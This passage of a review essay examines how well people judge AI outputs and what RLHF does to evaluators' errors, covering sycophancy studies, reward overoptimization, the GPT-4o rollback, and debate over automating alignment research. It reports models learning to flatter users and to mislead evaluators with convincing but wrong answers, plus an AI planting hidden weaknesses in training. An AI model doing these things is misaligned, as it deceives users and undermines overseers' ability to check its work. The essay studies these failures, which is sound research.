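Tests with inserted bugs measure whether an assistant can point to a real error, but in use an assistant will sometimes be wrong, and the evaluator has to notice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people, who each answered four two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a language model and could change their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of the four, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

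Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after questioning the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so if we treat them as judges of its answers, they failed to reject about 62% of the wrong ones. Combined with their 71% overall score, this implies that they approved about 82% of the right ones.

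The formula for approved answers implies that keeping only the answers the judges approved would raise the share of right answers from 75% to about 80%. This modestly supports claim 1, because people who did barely better than chance on their own could still improve on the answers of a much more accurate model. However, some of the improvement came from the model itself. In 20 of the 72 cases, it argued for the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand.

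Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. The chance of a bonus for effective questioning made no significant difference. In a second study, participants researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect.

Earlier results had been more promising. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people questioning a language model did better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data, they found that people did worse on factual questions after longer conversations. Much of the original success could have come from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, so it offers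 little help with answers beyond their own knowledge.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had more success by changing what the assistant showed. They asked crowd workers to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, and compared the answers with labels from high-quality human raters. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a model that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time. But on 280 sentences where the model's confidence was low, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

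The researchers tried nine forms of assistance on these difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved on the 69.3% accuracy that individual workers achieved alone in that round. It showed workers the model's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict, and raised accuracy to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the model's withheld verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, workers did much better if the verdict was right but significantly worse if it was wrong, so the overall improvement wasn't significant.

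Using the model's verdicts where it was confident and majority votes by unassisted workers on the other sentences gave 89.3% accuracy. Showing workers the evidence raised this to 91.3%, though some of that gain may have come from practice, because the assisted workers could include people from earlier rounds. In a later round, individual unassisted workers were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, and the combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted workers. Showing evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate.

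### What good judgment depends on

People judge best when an error is visible in the output itself. Refusals are easy to spot, invented details are fairly easy, and confident false statements are very hard. The robot backflip is easy to judge, which is one reason the results from robotics don't carry over to essays or legal advice.

People also judge better when they have something to check against. McAleese and colleagues' contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when they had a description of the inserted bug. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' study served a similar purpose. Only someone who already knows about an error can describe it, but a search engine can find quotations for people who don't. The results with quotations are therefore better evidence that people can judge answers they could not have written, at least when the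 answers consist of published facts.

The evidence about time is weaker because none of these studies varied the time given to otherwise identical judges. Hosking and colleagues' workers were clearly rushed, but Saunders and colleagues' labelers had no time limit and still missed most of the hidden flaws, and CriticGPT outperformed reviewers who typically spent 50 minutes. More time probably helps people who know what to look for. Short outputs should also help because there is less to check, but these studies didn't isolate length either.

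There is better evidence that relevant knowledge helps people judge well. The reviewers missed bugs partly because they lacked it, and it seems to explain much of the success in Bowman and colleagues' study. Jain and colleagues' workers also improved with practice. The importance of knowledge is a problem for claim 1, because a programmer who knows a Python library well enough to spot its misuse can probably also write the correct code. If the best judges are usually people who could do the task, judging may save them time without teaching a model much that they couldn't have demonstrated.

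### Did anyone test the same people at both?

Claim 1 compares two abilities within each person, and none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would have the same people write answers to some tasks and judge other answers to similar tasks, with an independent measure of quality for both. The researchers would then check whether each person could correctly rank answers that were better than anything she had written.

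Several studies came close to comparing how well the same person writes and judges. Saunders and colleagues' labelers wrote and judged summaries, and McAleese and colleagues' contractors inserted bugs, reviewed code and rated critiques, but neither team reported how each person did at both skills. OpenAI scored applicants for the InstructGPT project on both. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes how the researchers compared applicants' rankings with their own and graded demonstrations that applicants wrote for sensitive prompts. Comparing these scores would have shown whether good judges were also good writers, though only by the researchers' standards.

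Recchia and colleagues tested the same people before and after they saw a model's answers. But when a question has only two options, answering it and judging an answer are nearly the same task, as Leike and colleagues pointed out for yes-or-no questions. The participants improved because the model gave them information, so their improvement doesn't show that they found judging easier than answering.

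The usual statements of the gap don't supply the missing evidence. Lambert cites no study for his. McAleese and colleagues call it a fact that evaluation is typically faster and easier than demonstration, but they cite Leike and colleagues, who listed it as an assumption.

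## What training does to a judge's mistakes

Studies of human judges measure their accuracy on existing outputs. But RLHF changes the outputs by training the model to produce what the judge approves of, including what she approves of by mistake. A judge who ranks ordinary answers well may therefore be a poor choice for training.

### Ten rounds with the same judge

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good, 2% are wrong but convincing, and 88% are plainly wrong. A judge approves 80% of the good answers, 95% of the convincing errors and 5% of the plainly wrong answers. She judges this model well, approving only 7% of its bad answers overall. If she saw one good and one bad answer, and guessed if she approved both or neither, she would pick the good one more than 85% of the time.

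In each round, developers keep the answers the judge approves and retrain the model to produce good answers, convincing errors and plainly wrong answers in the same proportions as the approved set. Out of the first 1,000 answers, she approves 80 good ones, 19 convincing errors and 44 plainly wrong ones, so 56% of the retrained model's answers are good.

| Rounds | Good | Convincing errors | Plainly wrong | Judge's approval rate | Her false acceptance rate |
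|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 88% | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 56% | 13% | 31% | 59% | 32% |
| 2 | 76% | 21% | 3% | 81% | 85% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | about 0% | 85% | 95% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% | about 0% | 88% | 95% |

The first two rounds work very well because they remove most of the plain errors. After that, the judge mostly chooses between good answers and convincing errors, and she slightly favors the errors. Each round multiplies the ratio of convincing errors to good answers by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. The ratio starts at one to five, and by the tenth round convincing errors are the majority.

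The judge's standards never change, yet her false acceptance rate rises from 7% to 95% because more and more of the bad answers she sees are the kind she misses. Her approval rate also keeps rising, so developers who watch only that number will see what looks like steady progress.

The result depends on her approving convincing errors more often than good answers. If she approved only 70% of convincing errors, the model would give good answers 95% of the time after ten rounds. Over many rounds, even an error that was rare at first comes to dominate the model's answers if she approves it slightly more often than a good answer, but it does little harm if she approves it slightly less often.

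### What the penalty does

RLHF doesn't usually work in rounds of approval and rejection, but its ideal result has the same form. With the usual penalty for leaving the SFT model, training maximizes the policy's average reward minus β times the average log-ratio between its probabilities and the SFT model's. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

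where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for *r* and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

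If the reward is the logarithm of the judge's approval rate, then *e* to the power of *r*/β is the approval rate raised to the power of 1/β. Since 1/β rounds of selection weight outputs by the same factor, the table shows the RLHF optimum for β equal to 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. As β approaches zero, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, which in the example are the convincing errors.

The penalty discourages training from making rare kinds of answers common, which limits convincing errors for a while. But it discourages rare good answers equally, because it depends only on probabilities, not quality. The best β in the example is about 0.45, but developers could find it only by measuring how many answers are actually good, and they were relying on the judge for that measurement.

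### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimization precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" judge, whose scores counted as true quality by definition. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each of these models and tracked the policy's scores from both that model and the gold judge.

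The trained reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For choosing the best of *N* samples and for reinforcement learning, respectively, the curves were

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

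where *a* reflects the initial gain and *b* how quickly over-optimization erodes it. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for *N* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with *N* up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the study did not give an explicit law for the number of comparisons. Developers would need one to work out how many judgments to buy.

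Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the reward were true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, optimization would favor some outputs that scored well by luck, but true quality would still rise.

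Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

The gold judge in Gao and colleagues' experiment is correct by definition, so the experiment measures only how far a reward model departs from its judge. They acknowledge that it doesn't measure how far the judge departs from what people really want. Their example is a robotic hand in Christiano and colleagues' project that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually doing so. Convincing errors are failures of this kind, and studying them requires human judges.

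### A preference for agreement

People may consistently favor answers that agree with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

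"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human judgments encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted the human choice from these descriptions. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But people were also more likely to choose truthful answers, and no feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6%.

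Sharma and colleagues then tested judges directly with 266 misconceptions. For each one, the judges compared an answer that corrected the user and explained why with an answer that agreed with the user as convincingly as possible, which was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeable answer higher for 95% of all the misconceptions.

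Using this reward model to choose the best of several samples reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy measured, but reinforcement learning against it increased two. In a harder test, the researchers told a model to agree with users, then used the reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those a perfect judge selected.

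Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for the RLHF optimum to explain when optimization increases agreement with a false belief. Agreement increases exactly when the average of *e*^(*r*/β) is higher for the starting model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones. This can happen even if the correcting answers have a higher average reward.

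Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and get a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these get 0, but the remaining 10% are unusually charming and get 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so mild optimization reduces their share, from 50% to 45% at β = 2. Stronger optimization increases it, to 52% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 0.5, where almost all the agreeing answers are charming ones. Training with the same judge could therefore make a model more honest at first and then, if it continues, less honest than it was at the start.

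Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers earned a higher average reward than correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several ordinary samples made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

### More approval without more correct answers

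*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against an imperfect reward also makes a model harder for people to judge. On two tasks with known answers, people judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

In the reading task, the model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The researchers ran RLHF twice, with different reward models. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments that people made without a time limit, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

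In the programming task, the model solved problems from a benchmark that checks each solution with 34 tests on average. Ten college students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people typically wrote two or three simple tests.

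| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, and it fell by 1.8 points in the reading run with general preferences. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

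Most evaluators (71% to 90%, depending on the run) made more errors when judging the model's output after RLHF, but they hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes in both reading conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before (558 seconds against 540).

RLHF had changed the outputs in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. The model's invented evidence was more relevant to its answer, and its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and had an error that was easy to locate. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

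This is strong evidence that the problem in the ten-round example can occur with real people, although the conditions made it more likely. Three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage properly, and a reward based on two simple tests encourages programs that pass only simple tests. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. Still, the reading run that used judgments made without a time limit also made evaluators worse at judging, so giving the people who supply training judgments more time isn't enough by itself.

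An appendix to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports an experiment that rewarded only correct answers. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the model was not rewarded for good explanations, so its arguments were often unconvincing and evaluators said they were unsure. Developers who chose between the finished models by human approval could therefore have rejected the one whose correctness had improved.

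### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It began to reverse the update on April 28 because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account from OpenAI, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

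Automated evaluations before release found no general problem, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

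The user trial could not serve as an independent check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users give flattering answers more thumbs-ups in training, they will also do so in a test. The expert testers did better because they judged whether the model behaved as it should rather than whether they liked a particular answer. OpenAI said it would let impressions like theirs block future releases even when the test results look good.

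OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The case also involves a different weakness from the one in the programming experiment. Most users can probably recognize flattery when they look for it, but a thumbs-up records whether they liked an answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that judgments are especially biased toward agreement when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do, because a rater who believes a mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer answers that repeat it.

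### Asking the judge again

The usual remedy is to keep collecting judgments as the policy changes, which prevented lasting exploitation of the reward model in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts how much this should help. If developers cover the same total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score rises by

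$$b\,d \log k$$

Four rounds should therefore give twice the gain of two, but doubling the gain again would take 16 rounds. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge and a small policy of 410 million parameters. With one round, the gold score eventually collapsed below zero as the policy moved far from the SFT model. With repeated rounds, it stayed positive, even when each reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 prompts. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked better still.

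The most reliable method also restarted the policy from the SFT model in each round, because policies that had already over-optimized were hard to repair. But the gains leveled off after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that training results depend heavily on the judge. The researchers treated a strong reward model's scores as the truth. When that model scored outputs directly, a 70-billion-parameter model kept improving over three rounds. When they instead used a reward model trained on a preference dataset, online training barely improved on the SFT model, and the learned reward kept rising while the strong reward model's score fell.

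In these experiments the judge was right by definition, so fresh judgments could correct the reward model. The judge in the ten-round example also looks at new answers in every round, but convincing errors take over because she keeps approving them.

### Penalizing known faults

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the initial model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty can therefore limit the damage from the reward model's errors, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate.

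Shapira and colleagues propose a more specific penalty, which lowers the reward of answers that agree with a false belief by just enough to keep agreement at its original level. In the example with the charming answers, a penalty of 0.86 would bring agreement back from 85% to 50% at β = 0.5. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't tested the penalty in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among samples.

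This approach requires a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, but a policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. It also works only for faults that developers already know about, because evaluators who cannot see that a program is wrong don't know what to penalize.

### Better reasons and real results

A reward model can predict people's choices correctly for the wrong reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second of two answers because the first left out the game's name and was too long. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second answer, but praised its emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters. It would presumably have rated the answer just as highly if that claim had been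 false.

Wang and colleagues trained a judging model to give both the right verdict and the reasons human experts had given. The share of the experts' reasons that the model reproduced rose from 25% to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone had reduced that share. The model also beat one trained only on verdicts by 3% and 7% on two tests of judging. Using it as the reward model in RLHF improved the policy's creative writing results by 7%.

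This addresses the reward model's shortcuts, and asking people for reasons may also make them judge more carefully, though the experts' reasons can be wrong too. Assistance or sources can help human evaluators catch more errors before training begins, but a fair test would have to measure their accuracy again after the policy has trained against them.

Automatic checks can also correct the human judge's mistakes, because the result of running a program doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. Reddy M and Karmakar compared a judge that relied on a program's surface features with one that ran the program. When the surface-feature judge chose among 2,048 candidates, its choice was right on about 10% of test cases, a lower share than when it chose among 512. The judge that ran the programs reached 83%.

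They also trained a language model against a fixed reward model. The predicted reward rose, but the true score, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. Refitting the reward model on real results for a 10% sample left the true score six times as high. It also worked better than spending the same budget on new judgments from a language model, which supports the view that new judgments help less when the judge is fallible. In a smaller experiment, checking programs that the judge had selected was about ten times as efficient as checking random ones. This fits claim 2, although the feedback came from a computer and the tasks were simple.

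An automatic check catches only the errors it tests for. Wen and colleagues trained a model with an automatic programming reward based on two simple tests, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed others. Correctness increased when the reward used the full set of tests. Essays and medical opinions may have no comparable set of tests.

### Why imitation is less exposed

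Imitation trains a model to match demonstrations, not to find outputs that a judge approves. If 2% of the demonstrations contain convincing errors, the training loss is lowest when the model makes such errors 2% of the time, so further training doesn't favor a higher rate. The model may still make other mistakes, but it isn't rewarded for finding mistakes that people miss.

This protection weakens when judges select the demonstrations, as readers did by vote for many of those in LIMA. In the earlier example, one round of selection raises the share of convincing errors from 2% to 13% and the share of good answers from 10% to 56%, so a single round can provide much of the benefit of judgments with limited harm. When developers repeatedly fine-tune a model on its own highest-scoring answers, each training step is imitation, but the overall process is the same as in the table.

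Imitation can also teach sycophancy directly if demonstrators are too agreeable. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and concluded that its earlier training probably contributed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Before fine-tuning, the models largely did not give up an answer when the user objected, but every fine-tuned version sometimes did, apparently including those trained only on demonstrations.

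## Long and expert work: when checking is as hard as doing

Most of the evaluators described so far judged summaries, short programs or answers to questions. Some researchers extend claim 1 to work that takes experts months, and eventually to work that no expert could do. They have mostly argued about this for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some developers hope to hand much of this research to AI systems, and people would then have to judge research they could not have produced.

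### Is evaluation easier in general?

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, defends this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). In 2018 he and his coauthors had listed the claim that evaluating results is easier than producing them as an assumption, but in 2022 he called it "a very general principle".

Leike's examples go well beyond formal problems such as those in NP. Most spectators can tell who is winning a football match, though few could play in it. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies evaluate their employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working. Leike argues that if these evaluations were worthless, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

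Some of these examples are easy to evaluate because people selected them for it. Leike says that any sport worth watching has this property, so sports are poor evidence about activities that nobody designed for an audience. Employers also see the results of someone's work over months or years, while an evaluator in RLHF usually sees one output. Shoppers judge some products badly, and Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements. Shoppers can't measure what a supplement contains without a laboratory, and low-quality supplements often flood the market.

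Leike's most relevant example is scientific research. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of the papers. For papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time.

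Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe the same experiments less favorably, noting that the conference would have rejected about half of the accepted papers if it had repeated the process. The two descriptions are compatible. Suppose two committees each accept 250 of 1,000 papers and disagree about 230, so they agree on 77%. Each committee then accepts 115 papers that the other rejects, or 46% of its total. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%, so 77% is only moderately better than chance. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right.

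Leike says evaluation could be much harder when an AI system is deliberately deceptive or when the evaluator can't test the work. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. But evaluation can also fail without deception, and *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a later essay that adopts Leike's goal, begins with AI systems that aren't actively working against people.

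### Defects that buyers don't notice

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that checking is easier than doing. He attributes the principle to Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 study of learning from comparisons, but says this is his best guess at what Christiano thinks.

Wentworth starts with the things in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator and flip-flops. He expects that if he thoroughly researched one at random, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have no reason to remove them. He and Christiano had previously argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow indoor air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it, but a buyer standing in front of one feels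 only the cool air.

If Wentworth is right, a person who can't produce something often doesn't know what to look for when judging it. Training a model on her judgments would improve the qualities she notices in its work but not the others. This could happen without any attempt to deceive her.

Some readers disagreed with Wentworth's account of ordinary goods. One said that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever design decisions they would never have thought of. The same reader added that someone with enough time to study almost anything could improve it, and that a buyer only needs a product that makes her life better. Wentworth's standard is stricter than this, because a refrigerator can have a defect worth fixing and still be well worth buying. In another reply, a reader said that his claim could be tested, but that doing so would be laborious because someone would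 have to research a great many products in depth.

Another comment gave a reason why producing something can be easier than checking it. A producer can stick to methods she understands, while a checker has to assess whatever she is given. For example, anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. In practice, a reviewer can send back code she can't follow and ask for a simpler version. This helps when she knows she is confused, but not when she thinks she understands the code and has overlooked something.

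### Proposals that only look good

An earlier version of this dispute was about training. Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposed building an AI system just good enough to help people make faster progress on alignment. A critic in the essay's LessWrong discussion objected that training a system to write proposals that look promising to reviewers also rewards proposals that fool them.

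Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising proposals to a reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that picked a promising text at random would almost never pick a correct one. More time for review would reduce the number of persuasive but wrong texts. The commenter guessed that 2³⁰⁰ texts would look promising in a judgment made during training, and 2¹⁵⁰ would look promising to an expert who studied each proposal for five years. Even then, only about one promising text in a quadrillion would be correct.

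The obvious weakness of this calculation is that nobody writes proposals by picking texts at random. One reply pointed out that the same counting would imply that almost everything persuasive that human researchers write is wrong. The chance that a persuasive proposal is correct depends on how its author arrived at it. The critic answered that human authors know a lot about their own reasoning and can trust it to some extent, whereas an AI system might reason very differently and then invent an explanation that people can easily follow.

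One commenter suggested training a model to imitate existing alignment research instead, since imitation doesn't reward the model for fooling reviewers. This reverses the usual case for RLHF by making imitation the safer method for the work that is hardest to judge. But the model might only produce alignment research faster than people do, not better.

Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good proposals from bad ones that look good. He thought the claim that people can reject every bad proposal was probably false, but he was optimistic about the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

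He also argued that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, because developers can make up for rejected good proposals by generating more. In the earlier example, 10% of answers were good. When a judge approved 5% of the bad answers, 64% of the answers she approved were good. A stricter judge who approved only 8% of the good answers and 0.1% of the bad ones would raise that share to 90%. She would approve only about nine answers in every 1,000, but computers can generate many thousands. Her strictness doesn't help, however, with bad answers that look better to her than the good ones.

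Participants in the discussion also considered the effort of learning to evaluate. One thought it obvious that recognizing a good encryption system is easier than inventing one. Another replied with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers had spent years learning which attacks a system has to withstand, and the commenter guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort. Cryptographers still can't prove that AES is secure. If learning about attacks counts as part of evaluation, then by that estimate evaluating AES was harder than designing it. But once cryptographers have this knowledge, they can use it to judge many systems.

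### An advantage that runs out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more limited claim in a 2024 series of essays. He wrote that he takes months or years to write a paper but can tell within a couple of hours whether someone else's is any good, although detecting fraud might take longer. He expected teams of experts to spend a lot of time on every example used in RLHF, and thought this would let them catch much of the misbehavior of systems somewhat more capable than themselves.

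But he expected this advantage to run out. His analogy was that GPT-2 or even GPT-3 couldn't reliably detect deliberate misbehavior by GPT-4, even if evaluating is easier than generating. On this view, the gap lets evaluators judge work slightly beyond their own ability, but they need other methods for anything harder.

Even the limited version may overstate how easy it is to judge papers. A reader can often spot a bad paper in two hours, but telling a merely sound paper from an important one is harder. Psychologists built on some findings for years before attempts to replicate them failed. Expert time is also expensive. At two hours per judgment, 10,000 judgments would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year.

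### How rare flaws are, and how much they matter

Much of the disagreement is about how often evaluators miss flaws and how much harm those flaws do. Wentworth expects most things people buy or delegate to have important flaws that go unnoticed. His critics expect this to be less common, or think work can be useful despite its flaws.

How much harm missed flaws do depends on how the work fits together. Suppose reviewers approve 100 pieces of work, and each has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw they missed. If the pieces are separate experiments, about 98 are still useful, and later experiments may expose the other two. If they are parts of a machine that fails when any part fails, the machine has only a 13% chance of working. A comment on Wentworth's essay described a project like this, with 100 workers and no chance to test the product before launch. Even after it failed, a worker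 couldn't tell whether he had done his own part correctly.

People who defend delegation also argue that an evaluator doesn't have to find every flaw herself. A reviewer might need weeks to find a security hole in a large program, but if someone else points to it, she can usually confirm it quickly by carrying out the attack. Assisted evaluation is based on this idea, but it makes her job easier only if the assistant finds the flaw and the flaw can be demonstrated.

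Events in 2026 provide some evidence of how well people can check long and expert work, and they show what makes some kinds of work easier to check than others. None of them included a comparison of judgments with demonstrations as training data, so they can't show which would produce a better model.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the clearest contrast, because people can write the same kind of argument either for human readers or for a computer. In February, OpenAI published a model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had not appeared online. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, the company first claimed six likely solutions and then withdrew one. OpenAI had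 good reason to avoid a public mistake, but it still misjudged one of the proofs.

In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal model. The manuscript is 249 pages long, and according to Quartz (2026), each problem had gone unsolved for at least ten years. This time OpenAI also supplied versions of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, and Quartz reports that the files contain no "sorry".

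A reader can now know that the formal theorems are true without following 249 pages of argument. But somebody still has to confirm that each formal theorem means what the manuscript claims. If the translation into Lean gets a definition wrong, the computer will correctly verify a proof of a different theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) adds that people still have to decide whether the question matters. OpenAI's staff helped with the formal proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, so this way of checking also took expert work.

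A reliable checker also makes it acceptable for a model to fail most of the time. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 per result but didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. If the model had solved only one problem in 50, each proof would have cost up to $100,000, but the checker would have rejected any faulty proofs. At the same success rate, if a human judge approved even 2% of faulty proofs, about half of the approved proofs would be wrong.

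### Research with reproducible results

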